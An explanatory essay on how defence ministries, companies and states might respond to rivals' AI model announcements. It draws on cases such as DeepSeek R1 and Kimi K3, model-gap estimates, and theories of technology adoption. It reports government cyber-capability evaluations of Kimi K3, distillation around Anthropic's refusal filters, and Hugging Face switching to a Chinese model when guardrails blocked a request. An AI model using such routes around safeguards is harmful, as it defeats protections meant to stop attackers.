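# Reacting to a rival's AI model or keeping to one's own programme

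## The choice that a rival's new model presents

Companies and governments that develop or use artificial intelligence (AI) watch one another's models closely. *Frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, come mostly from American companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba follow some months behind. Estimates of this lag, the *model gap*, range from three months to about seven, according to *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* (2026), a Cipher Brief article on military uses of AI.

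When a rival announces a stronger model, a developer, ministry or armed force must decide whether to change its plans. It can spend more, release its own next model sooner, or drop a safety test to save time. It can also keep its plans and concentrate on using the AI it already has. Officials in Washington and Beijing have recommended versions of this second course, often in speeches where they also promise to get ahead of the rival.

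### One ministry and five plans

A hypothetical defence ministry is in a country with one frontier AI developer, whose best model is the best the ministry can use. About three hundred logistics officers are trying it out, and intelligence analysts will get it in June if it passes four months of safety tests. In February, a laboratory in a rival country claims to have matched the model and publishes test scores to support the claim. The minister wants to know by Friday how the ministry will respond.

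There are five plans it could change, and "respond" means something different for each.

The ministry could raise development spending, by paying the home company to train a larger model or by funding a second laboratory. This would take many months to produce a model, so it wouldn't offer an immediate response to the one the rival has just announced. The spending would help only if the ministry is limited by the quality of its model, which is probably not the case, since only three hundred people use the model it already has.

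Officials who agree to respond by changing release dates may still disagree about whether to make them earlier or later. The ministry could press the home company to publish its next model early, to keep customers and prestige. Or it could ask the company to hold the model back or release it to a few users first, to guard against *distillation*, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy some of its abilities. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, warns that adversaries do not need to break into the Pentagon's systems when they can extract the logic of the publicly released models those systems are built on.

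The ministry could also cut its safety tests from four months to one. The analysts would then have the tool by March, but it would still have any faults that only the longer tests would have caught. The rival's scores don't show whether the ministry's tool is ready.

The fourth plan is *adoption*, which means bringing AI into regular use, including the data, training, procurement and changed procedures this requires. The ministry could run more courses and sign contracts faster, but it could have done so in January for the same reasons.

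If the rival's model can find weaknesses in software, however, the ministry has reason to patch its networks now, and how fast it should patch depends directly on what the rival can do. Stan (2026) reported in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* that in September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as a risk to Chinese infrastructure. A warning like that is a reason to protect power stations, but it doesn't settle whether China should also train a larger model.

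A rough way to sort the five is to ask whether each change would have been a good idea the week before the announcement. More training courses usually would have been, so the announcement is an occasion for them but not a new reason. Shorter safety tests would have been a good idea only if the existing tests were already too long. Emergency patching may well not have been a good idea then and still be right now, because the news has changed the danger.

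### Reaction, racing and own-programme focus

A *reaction* is a change of plan made because of a rival's capability. All five changes count as reactions if the rival's model is the reason for them. *Racing* is narrower and means putting speed relative to a rival above other aims, including safety. The ministry that patches its servers in February is reacting without racing. A ministry can also race when there has been no announcement, because it fears one.

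*Own-programme focus* is the policy of setting goals, dates and safety rules according to one's own needs and not changing them when a rival announces a model. Under this policy, the analysts still get their tool in June, after four months of tests.

The policy depends on the difference between announced and fielded capability. *Announced capability* is what a developer says, or its published test scores suggest, that its model can do. *Fielded capability* is what an organisation can do in its real work with the AI it has put into use. Getting from the first to the second requires adoption, and the number of users measures only part of that. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September 2026 that up to 2 million people a week were using the department's platform GenAI.mil, as MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reported; before its launch, perhaps 80,000 people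 in the whole department used AI. These figures show a large rise in adoption, but they do not measure how much better the department now plans a convoy or reads a satellite image.

An organisation that keeps to its own programme may still go as fast as it safely can. Keeping to its programme differs from *pacing*, the deliberate slowing of AI progress, though the two are easy to confuse. Stanley himself rejected calls to slow development while praising the daily use of GenAI.mil.

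The policy also does not require a ministry to stop gathering intelligence about its rivals. Intelligence can still alter the plan, because the policy holds only under certain conditions and the ministry needs to know whether they still hold. Published scores are not enough to establish this. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China operates models that are not publicly available, so the real gap may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. A ministry can use such reports in its threat assessments and defences without moving the June date.

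Keeping to one's own programme is harder to distinguish from racing on adoption. Many writers who play down the race for the best model still want to win a race to adopt AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* argues that adoption will determine whether the American or the Chinese military wins the AI race. Jamie Fitzgibbon, a programme manager at the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, put training and adoption above the technology itself. He still spoke of a "modern-day arms race" in which the first to finish writes the rules, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *AI Development is the 'Modern-Day Arms Race,' DIU Says*. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) describes how the Trump administration has at times measured the race by market share. In a January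 2026 memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded an "AI-first" force. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, reads this as a mandate for "wartime speeds" of adoption.

All of these set the pace by somebody else's progress or by the clock. If the invented ministry cuts its four months of tests after a report that the rival's analysts already use such a tool, it is racing, even though the race is over adoption.

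### Companies, host states and buyers

A company controls the first three plans directly: its research budget, its release dates and the safety rules for its models. Adoption happens mostly among its customers. Unlike a ministry, a company also risks losing those customers to a better or cheaper model within weeks. A rival's announcement can therefore hurt a company that depends on selling models, even if nobody ever makes anything useful with the new model. This makes keeping to its own programme riskier for a company than for armed forces, at least in the short run.

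A state that hosts frontier developers has powers over them that no other state has, because it can fund them, regulate them and decide where they may sell. The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate* reported that Michael, a senior Pentagon official, vowed to use tools including export controls against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government. But the ministry of a host state is still a customer. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) complained that the Pentagon buys access to AI capabilities without controlling them, because private companies carry out the training, testing and further development.

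According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, senior officials of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, argued that without Anthropic's Mythos model they would find it far harder to detect and patch weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems. The NSA kept using Anthropic's products despite the original ban. One recently departed official said that giving up Mythos would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament". Stanley used the same phrase to argue against slowing AI development, but the former official was referring to the loss of a tool already in use, which would have resulted from a domestic dispute regardless of what China announced.

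If the invented ministry were in a country with no frontier developer, it would have little control over two of its five plans, development spending and release dates. It could still choose its safety rules, speed of adoption, defences and supplier, and the choice of supplier matters most when a new model appears. Such a state may also want to use a rival's model. In July 2026, The Washington Post described worry about the American lead as two Chinese models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8, were about to become available to anyone with powerful enough computers. These are *open-weight* models, which means the developer publishes their trained parameters. According to the same report, Hugging Face, an American company, tried to use commercial AI tools against an attempted hack, ran into guardrails meant to stop the tools from aiding attackers, and turned to a Chinese model.

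Buyers have to weigh the risks of depending on American or Chinese suppliers. The American government put export controls on Anthropic's newest models in 2026, and Chinese models cost much less, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026). In the same article, Emily Weinstein of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission warned that wide adoption of Chinese AI in the Global South could leave countries reliant on Chinese infrastructure. A buyer that keeps to its own programme therefore still needs a plan in case its supplier or its supplier's government cuts off access.

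### The argument in four premises

Put as strictly as it allows, the case for keeping to one's own programme runs:

1. Announcements are weak evidence of usable capability.
2. Advantage comes mainly from adoption.
3. Reacting provokes the rival and weakens safety.
4. No decisive advantage or immediate threat is at stake.

Therefore one should keep to one's own programme.

The first three premises are empirical claims about what usually happens, and evidence can show how often it does. The fourth is a condition that a decision-maker has to check in each case. If it fails, the conclusion does not follow, even if the other three premises are true. For example, knowing that most announcements are exaggerated does not help a ministry whose networks a new model can break into this week.

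*Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, by Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, offers some support for the first premise. Qian argues that American observers overreact to selective evidence of Chinese progress and mistake ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities. For example, China's large electricity supply impresses people even though what Chinese developers lack is advanced chips. Yet Qian relies on published evaluations to show that China is behind. The essay is evidence that people misread news about a rival, but it does not show that test scores are uninformative, which is closer to what a defender of the premise needs.

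The usual argument for the second premise starts from the *integration delay*, the time between a model's release and its effective use in an organisation's work. The Cipher Brief calls a lead of a few months "effectively meaningless" from a military standpoint, because armed forces take years to absorb AI. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official quoted in the article, qualifies this by saying that speed of deployment is decisive once models are "good enough". Below that level, a better model may allow work that a worse one could not do, regardless of training and procurement. The premise is therefore safest for tasks that the ministry's present model can do.

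The third premise combines two claims, that reacting weakens safety and that it provokes the rival, and either can be true without the other. A ministry that secretly shortens its safety tests weakens safety without provoking anyone. Announcing a vast new laboratory may provoke the rival even if the ministry keeps all its safety rules. Faster training for payroll clerks does neither. The premise therefore counts against some reactions but hardly applies to others.

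A *decisive advantage*, in the fourth premise, is a lead large enough to give its holder lasting dominance over rivals. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen writes that the word "race" suggests a finish line, a winner and a loser, and perhaps a decisive edge for the winner. He quotes the writer Dan Wang, who doubts this because Chinese developers are close enough to follow soon after any American breakthrough. Unless the advantage took effect at once, the United States would probably lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb. Roggeveen answers that being first with the bomb mattered in the Second World War, and that coming second or third mattered less in the Cold War. On this view, the premise depends on how powerful AI becomes and on how close the rivals already are to open war, which no test of a model can measure.

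The argument also holds only if one's own programme is sound, which none of its four premises states. The advice to stick to the programme is little help to a ministry with a three-hundred-person trial and no plan beyond June. A rival's success may be the first sign that one's own plan was poor, and a good reason to review it.

The argument also doesn't apply equally to the five plans. It is strongest against rushing a release and weakening safety rules, and its second premise counts against extra spending on models wherever adoption is the bottleneck. It supports adoption, though at the ministry's own speed, and gives very little reason to oppose stronger defences.

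### Who has given the advice

The clearest American argument for keeping to one's own programme dates from November 2023, when Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, and Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, presented a strategy for adopting AI. According to the Department of Defense's *DOD Releases AI Adoption Strategy* (2023), Martell said that the plan aimed to strengthen the organisation in which people put data and AI to use, rather than pick out a handful of capabilities that would "beat our adversaries", since "what wins today might not win tomorrow". On that reasoning, a force that chooses its tools to match a rival's latest will soon have to choose again.

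Hicks said at the briefing that the United States was not in an AI race with China (AFCEA, *Data Remains Key to Military Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, 2023) and denied that it sought an arms race (Amber Wang, *Pentagon unveils AI strategy to boost US 'decision advantage' in China competition*). But she also named "decision advantage" as the main reason for adopting AI and promised that America would continue to come out ahead. In January 2025 she drew four lessons for competition with China: stay focused on top priorities, treat delivery as paramount, use one's own strengths, and attend to one's own actions and words (Olay, *Deputy Defense Secretary outlines plan tied to strategic competition with China*). These fit the advice to keep to one's own programme well, but they were about competition in general, and the speech was titled "Outpacing the PRC".

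Nand Mulchandani reached a similar position for a different reason when he was acting director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. In Breaking Defense's *China Is Not Ahead Of US On AI*, he maintained that the United States led in the kinds of AI that matter most for future warfare, and that the question was how quickly the Pentagon could adopt what American companies had built. His argument depends on the United States being ahead, so an official who believed it was behind could accept his reasoning and still want to react.

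The most recent statement of this kind came in July 2026 from Katherine Sutton, the assistant secretary of war for cyber policy (the Trump administration has renamed the defence department). In *Remarks of Katherine Sutton* (Sutton, 2026), she told a conference on Capitol Hill that private companies set the pace of the technology and that the department "must drive the pace" of its own adoption. She rejected a "wait and see" approach to adversaries. Much of the speech concerns routine parts of adoption, such as tools that once went unused because the department lacked the policies or data to use them. Yet she also wants the department to be the "first mover" with an advantage over "fast followers". That means acting before the rival does, which is closer to racing on adoption than to disregarding the rival.

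China's leaders use a formula that closely resembles the advice to keep to one's own programme. In Busan in October 2025, Xi Jinping told Donald Trump that China had no intention to challenge or supplant anyone and had always focused on "managing China's own affairs well", according to the official English account by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. He was speaking about the country's development over seven decades, not AI.

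The main text on AI itself is Xinhua's official account, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), of a session held in April 2025 by the Communist Party's top leadership body. In it, Xi calls for self-reliance and a strong orientation toward applications. Commentators in DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford collection of responses to the session, noticed that the account did not mention large language models or superintelligence, which dominate such discussions in Silicon Valley, but cautioned that it gave only a brief glimpse of the party's thinking. In written testimony to the House of Representatives' select committee on China, Kyle Chan described the same emphasis across Chinese policy and industry, with more attention to efficient models, adoption and AI in the physical world than to a single contest for the most advanced model. However, he called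 these "several different AI races" and attributed them partly to constraints on Chinese industry. In the English summary of the Politburo session, Xi also stresses that China should achieve superiority in AI. The Chinese texts therefore support a programme built around China's own needs, but they do not show indifference to the United States.

Among companies, the statement closest to advising others to keep to their plans when a rival announces a better model comes from Ferris, a witness at a Senate Armed Services hearing. Ferris's firm says it works on "operationalizing AI" in real missions as well as on inventing models, which describes its business but does not give that advice.

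## What an announcement reveals about a rival's capability

The case for keeping to one's own programme starts from the premise that announcements are weak evidence of usable capability. The more often developers that have fallen short make the same announcements as those that have caught up, the weaker that evidence is. They probably do so fairly often, because they choose which scores to publish and still need customers and investors.

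### What the ministry should believe

The invented ministry can put rough numbers on this, which are also invented. In January, its analysts gave the rival laboratory a 20% chance of having caught up with the home company's model. A laboratory that had caught up would announce it with probability 0.9, and one that had not would make much the same announcement with probability 0.45. Out of 100 laboratories in this position, 20 have caught up and 18 of them announce it. The other 80 have not, and 36 of them announce it anyway. That makes 54 announcements, of which 18 are true:

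P(caught up | announcement) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.45) = 0.18 / 0.54 = 1/3

After the February announcement, the ministry should therefore put the chance that the rival is level at about 33%, up from 20%. The rival is still twice as likely to be behind.

Suppose a government institute tests the rival's model, and the test gives the right answer 90% of the time whether or not the rival has caught up. On average, 16.2 of the 18 laboratories that told the truth would pass, as would 3.6 of the 36 that did not. The ministry's belief that the rival has caught up should rise to 16.2/19.8, or about 82%, if the model passes, and drop to about 5% if it fails.

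The test changes the estimate much more than the announcement does, because a model that falls short passes only one time in ten. But the test has to be independent. If the institute reran the laboratory's published questions, a model trained to do well on them would pass again, and the ministry would learn very little.

The ministry can also calculate what such a test is worth. Suppose a reaction costs $100 million, and failing to react to a rival that has caught up causes $300 million in damage, all of which the reaction would have prevented. At a belief of one third, the ministry expects to lose $100 million whether or not it reacts. If it tests first and reacts only to a pass, it pays for the reaction in about 37% of cases and misses a real catch-up in about 3%, so its expected cost falls to about $47 million. It should therefore be willing to pay up to about $53 million for the test.

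The computing needed to test a rival's claim costs far less than a $100 million reaction to it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, puts the model fees for one attempt at a long simulated cyberattack at roughly $85 with a leading American model. That figure excludes staff and the work of building the simulation. Verification is still worth paying for before any expensive reaction, but only if the result could change a ministry's decision.

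### Why announcements overstate and understate

Published scores overstate a model's capability if its developer trained it towards the published tests. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly for this reason. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public and private tests and concluded that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. The private tests may overstate the gap somewhat, because testers sometimes run Chinese models through outside hosting companies that serve degraded versions.

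When a developer uses distillation to raise its model's scores, those scores don't show that it could have reached them alone. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* draws on an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. By that estimate, the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months, and distillation closes about half of that gap. The estimate is rough because there is little evidence to calibrate it. Whether an ability was copied matters more for forecasts than for present danger. A copied ability to write software works as well as any other, but a developer that depends on copying may slow down if the leader cuts off access.

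A shortage of chips is another reason for doubt. A laboratory can produce test scores with a few running copies of a model, but an army or an economy needs thousands. News Anyway's *Kimi K3 AI Model Rattles Markets and Splits Expert Opinion* (2026) puts one recent Chinese model's published parameters at roughly 1.56 terabytes. An Nvidia H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so loading one copy takes at least twelve. This limits the model's Chinese users most. The American companies Together AI and Modal offered it on their own machines the day its parameters came out.

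Announcements can also understate what a rival has. According to a ChinaTalk article, Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models inside the company for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to rush theirs out. The article therefore adds two months to the American lead calculated from release dates. A Chinese ministry that reads an American announcement is probably learning about a capability that has existed for some time.

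Secret models are harder to account for. In the invented example, silence from the rival would have lowered the ministry's estimate from 20% to about 4%, but only because the analysts assumed that a successful laboratory announces its success nine times in ten. A military laboratory that never publishes is silent whether or not it has succeeded, so its silence should leave the estimate at 20%.

### DeepSeek R1

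In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem step by step before it answers. DeepSeek published the model's parameters, along with scores close to those of OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI had first shown four months earlier.

The model's low training cost caused the alarm. As 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* recounts, DeepSeek claimed to have trained it for just $6 million, while American companies were spending tens of millions. The investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's Sputnik moment. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, the largest one-day loss in US stock market history. President Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring some releases forward.

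The $6 million figure covered only part of DeepSeek's costs. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model from which it built R1, put the final training run at about $5.6 million, based on an assumed rental price for the chips. The company stated there that this excluded earlier research and experiments. People who compared the figure with an American laboratory's whole budget were therefore comparing the cost of one training run with all of a company's spending.

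Later analysis supported part of the original excitement. 80,000 Hours still credits DeepSeek with a revolutionary ability to get more out of fewer chips. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, the May 2025 version of R1 scores about 142. That is level with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, and five points below OpenAI's o3, released in April. R1 was therefore close to the frontier but had not reached it.

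The idea that R1 had made American models uncompetitive fared worse. In September 2025, CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, security, adoption and cost (of use, not training). CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so it is not a disinterested judge of Chinese products. But even Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), who are enthusiastic about Chinese open models, write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that no one used R1 "to do any economically valuable work". That is surely too sweeping for a model that anyone could download. If it is even roughly right, R1 is a very good example of announced capability exceeding fielded capability.

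The investors who sold Nvidia shares had also assumed that cheaper training would reduce demand for chips. By that summer, the share price had passed its earlier peak.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The company said in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* that K3 still trailed two American models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in overall performance.

Moonshot published results from 35 tests, and K3 came first in about seven of them, according to The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*. The company ran the models with three different sets of software, so the conditions were not identical, a common weakness of such scores. Even so, the outside testing firm Artificial Analysis got results close to Moonshot's claims, giving K3 57 points on its index, against 60 for Fable 5 and 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found that K3's rate of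 made-up answers was 51%, up from 39% for its predecessor, which would matter a good deal to an intelligence analyst.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, called the release of K3 "concerning". He wrote that the United States was undermining itself by blocking data centres, adding state regulations and pushing for advance approval of frontier models. K3's release did not change the merits of any of those policies. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that by September K3 had fallen from third to ninth place in the Artificial Analysis ranking, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had all released newer models.

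K3 did much worse at attacking computer systems. A week after the release, the British and American institutes published a joint test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one part, models had to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Those models reached the most serious level, where the attacker can run any code on the target, on an average of 20 flaws, and K3 reached it on none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 got to step 17 on average and the best American models to step 28.5.

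The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the uneven results. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Fable 5. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so a model that learned from Fable's answers would have seen few answers to such requests. The scores fit this explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that Moonshot put less effort into cyberattack tasks.

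Average scores can also understate the danger. K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one attempt out of ten. If that is its true rate, someone who let it try ten times would have about a 65% chance of at least one success. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the chance would be lower against a real organisation, but not zero against a small, badly defended one.

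K3's announcement is harder to dismiss than R1's. Its developer made a fairly modest claim, which an outside tester largely confirmed, and Cloutier and colleagues judge that K3 can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. The first premise was safer in January 2025 than it is now. What the claim meant for the ministry still depended on which capability it was worried about, and the published index scores would not have shown that K3 was so much weaker at cyberattacks.

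### How large the model gap is

Epoch AI, UK AISI and CAISI have recently measured gaps of four to eight months, but their measurements cover different models and skills.

| Source | What it compares | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, general ability | Since 2023 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models from any country, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
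| UK AISI | Two Chinese open-weight models and closed frontier models, cyber skills only | First half of 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, overall capability | April 2026 | About 8 months |

Epoch's four-month figure depends on a generous rule for when an open-weight model has caught up. For each day, its researchers took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the best model overall was not clearly better, meaning that the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of their statistical resamples. When they required the open model to have the higher score outright, the gap grew to six months. Epoch adds that the real gap may be larger still, since closed laboratories do not always release their best models.

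UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well on short cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. It warns against drawing conclusions about other skills, and against assuming that open models will soon match the jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. When GLM-5.2 came out, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described it as matching the newer Claude Opus 4.8 at carrying out long tasks on its own. CAISI (2026) concluded that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release but behind the American frontier.

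Some reports measure the gap in test scores rather than months, which can make it look very different. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* cites a Bloomberg Intelligence finding that Chinese models trailed by 3% on LiveBench, a set of tests, down from 15% earlier in the year. DeepSeek's latest model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4. A small difference in scores can still take months to close, especially on a test where the best models already answer most questions correctly. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in November that the gap could reach nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. It is not clear whether the gap is shrinking.

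Better measurement may not calm anyone either. Sacks himself put the American lead at six to nine months, close to what the institutes find, and concluded that "every month counts". Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could comfortably slow down, and none had a clear answer. A ministry that wants to use a test should decide beforehand which result would change its plan.

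### The Fifth Generation project

Governments have reacted to a rival's AI announcement before. In October 1981, at a conference in Tokyo, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry presented plans for a "fifth generation" of computers that could reason from stored knowledge, understand speech and translate between languages. A new institute, ICOT, began the work in 1982 and was to develop the machines within ten years. Japan had no such machine at the time, but *The Fifth Generation* (1983), by the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck, warned Americans that they could lose their lead in computing and called for a national response.

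The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, launched its Strategic Computing Initiative the same year. Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office, already wanted such a large programme, and fear of Japan helped to win support for it in Congress. In *Strategic Computing* (2002), the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman put the extra spending at about $1 billion over ten years. DARPA planned a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help the navy manage battles. It hoped a general advance in machine intelligence would make these possible, but that advance did not happen.

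The threat from Japan's Fifth Generation computer project did not materialise. ICOT, the institute that ran the project, built working parallel computers, some with hundreds of processors, and wrote a programming language and an operating system for them. These were real research achievements, but Japanese computer companies had little use for specialised machines while ordinary ones were getting faster every year. The New York Times reported in June 1992 that the project had cost more than $400 million and that the government was offering its software free to anyone.

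The American reaction did pay for useful work. Carnegie Mellon University and the company Martin Marietta built early self-driving vehicles, and their research contributed to later driverless cars. DARPA's money also supported speech recognition and parallel computers such as the Connection Machine. This work was worth doing whatever Japan achieved, and Congress might not have paid for it without the scare. But reacting to a scare is a poor way to choose projects, because the size of the scare had little to do with what American researchers could deliver in ten years.

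The comparison with R1 and K3 is limited, because DeepSeek and Moonshot released models that anyone could try, while Japan had announced a plan. A sceptic in 1983 had nothing to test and could only argue about whether the plan was feasible.

### When there is no time to check

If the rival has caught up and the ministry waits for tests to confirm it before acting, the ministry may not have enough time left to respond.

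With the invented figures, testing first saves the ministry $53 million on average, before the institute's fee. The delay does harm only if the rival has caught up, and the probability of that at this stage is one third. Waiting is therefore better unless it would add more than about $160 million to the damage in that case. A few weeks' delay in closing a hole in the power grid's software might add that much, but the same delay in funding a second laboratory hardly would, since the laboratory would need many months to produce a model anyway.

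Checking can also be quick. UK AISI and CAISI published their results on K3 seven days after its release, a small part of the four-to-seven-month gap between closed and open models. UK AISI describes this gap as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available to everyone. But the institutes could run only some of their tests in that first week because of how Moonshot was hosting K3, and they could not have tested a secret model at all.

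When no test is possible in time, the ministry has to act on its current belief, and it can start with the cheapest measures. Suppose that emergency patching costs $40 million and would prevent $160 million of damage if the rival's model is as good as claimed. At the January belief of 20%, patching would have prevented $32 million of damage on average, less than it cost. At one third, the average rises to about $53 million, so the announcement justifies patching straight away. The ministry should still wait for the test before paying for a second laboratory.

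## Why adoption may matter more than having the best model

Even if tests confirm that the rival laboratory has caught up, the ministry won't know what the rival's armed forces can do with the model. The second premise is that this depends mainly on adoption. The political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Michael Horowitz supplied much of the theory behind this premise. Ding studies how new technologies change the balance between economies, and Horowitz studies which armed forces benefit from new ways of fighting. Most of their evidence comes from technologies far older than today's AI models.

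### Ding: spreading a technology through the economy

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that a country overtakes its rivals by spreading a general-purpose technology through its economy faster than they do, and that inventing it first matters much less. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, has uses in most industries and keeps improving for decades. Its full benefits come only after other machines and working methods have changed to suit it.

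Ding argues that a country rises by spreading new technology through its economy, and he rejects the older view that it rises by dominating the newest industry. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but it was the United States that overtook Britain. Ding credits the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American factories. Japan did not overtake the United States, even though its companies led in consumer electronics in the 1980s. Computers spread more widely and quickly through the American economy, which had a productivity boom in the 1990s.

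In Ding's explanation, ordinary engineers matter more than famous inventors. During the Industrial Revolution, British mill owners needed people who could fit machines to their particular mills, and mechanics' institutes taught such people in evening lectures. Computer science degrees served a similar purpose in the late twentieth century. The equivalent for AI would be many people who can connect a model to a hospital's records or an army's supply system.

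*Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a round table on the book, includes several objections and Ding's replies. David Kang thinks that Japan was never likely to catch up because it had far fewer people, and that it then lost decades of growth by putting off economic reforms. Ding replies that Japan's economy reached 71% of the size of America's in the early 1990s, while China's is now at about 65%. This addresses the point about population but not the delayed reforms, which could explain much of Japan's decline even if computers had spread there as fast as in America.

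Another reviewer, Daniel Drezner, objects that people can recognise a general-purpose technology only in hindsight, and that its benefits arrive too late for politicians to plan around. Ding replies that there are early signs, such as the number of technical fields whose patents use the technology's vocabulary. The delay is a bigger problem for a defence ministry. As Ding and Dafoe pointed out in *Engines of Power* (2021), industrial dynamos appeared in the 1870s, but electricity didn't have its full effect on manufacturing productivity until the 1920s. A model gap of a few months looks trivial on that scale, but a minister who fears a war within three years can't wait decades for the benefits of adoption.

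The historian Victor Seow asks how a government would know whether a technology had spread successfully. He recalls a Russian story in which smiths fit tiny horseshoes to a clockwork flea. The work is brilliant, but the flea can no longer dance. Similarly, a ministry could give all its staff an AI model and find that its paperwork takes longer.

Ding and Dafoe apply the theory to armed forces, with electricity as their main case. Navies used it for searchlights, wireless and gunnery, and by 1914 about half the British battle fleet could fire its guns together from a central position. Many of these improvements were minor, but together they gave an advantage. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in battle in 1904, but its electrical industry was too weak to build on this. Russian electricity production per head did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

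Ding and Dafoe conclude that general-purpose technologies favour armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry. This supports the idea that adoption may matter more than having the best model, but it also limits what a ministry can achieve by signing contracts faster, since it can't quickly produce thousands of engineers.

### Horowitz: money and organisational change

The theory in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (Horowitz, 2010) applies more directly to armed forces. Horowitz argues that who adopts a military innovation and who benefits from it are determined by how much money it requires and how hard the organisational change is. The change is harder if a force has to rethink its main job or if the innovation threatens the standing of its leading people, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

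Aircraft carriers cost a lot of money and require a navy to change how it fights. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) recounts that the Royal Navy invented the carrier in 1918. It was also the best navy in the world at using battleships, so it wanted aircraft mainly to spot targets for them. The Japanese and American navies used carriers as mobile airfields and transformed naval warfare. After the Second World War, most other navies gave up on matching the Americans and bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to use against carriers.

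Nuclear weapons cost a lot but require much less reorganisation, since even a crude bomb gives its owner enormous power. They therefore widened the gap between the major powers and everyone else. Suicide bombing is cheap but hard for an established organisation to take up. The Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA already had methods that worked for them and never adopted it, while al-Qaeda did. The Soviet navy had money and experts who had learned from Germany's experience, but it never built a carrier to compare with the American ones, according to Al Jundi's summary of the book *The Diffusion of Military Power*.

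A leader's innovation can also reduce the value of what the leader already owns. When Britain introduced the dreadnought, a much more powerful battleship, it made older battleships obsolete, including its own. Germany had fewer old ships to replace and, though weaker at first, narrowed the gap.

The evidence on suicide bombing is less clear than it looks. The political scientists Stathis Kalyvas and Ignacio Sánchez-Cuenca explain the same choices by popular support, since a group may avoid suicide attacks if it would lose supporters by using them. Horowitz accepts that popular support could matter but claims his theory fits more groups. The two theories make similar predictions for several groups, so those cases can't show which is right.

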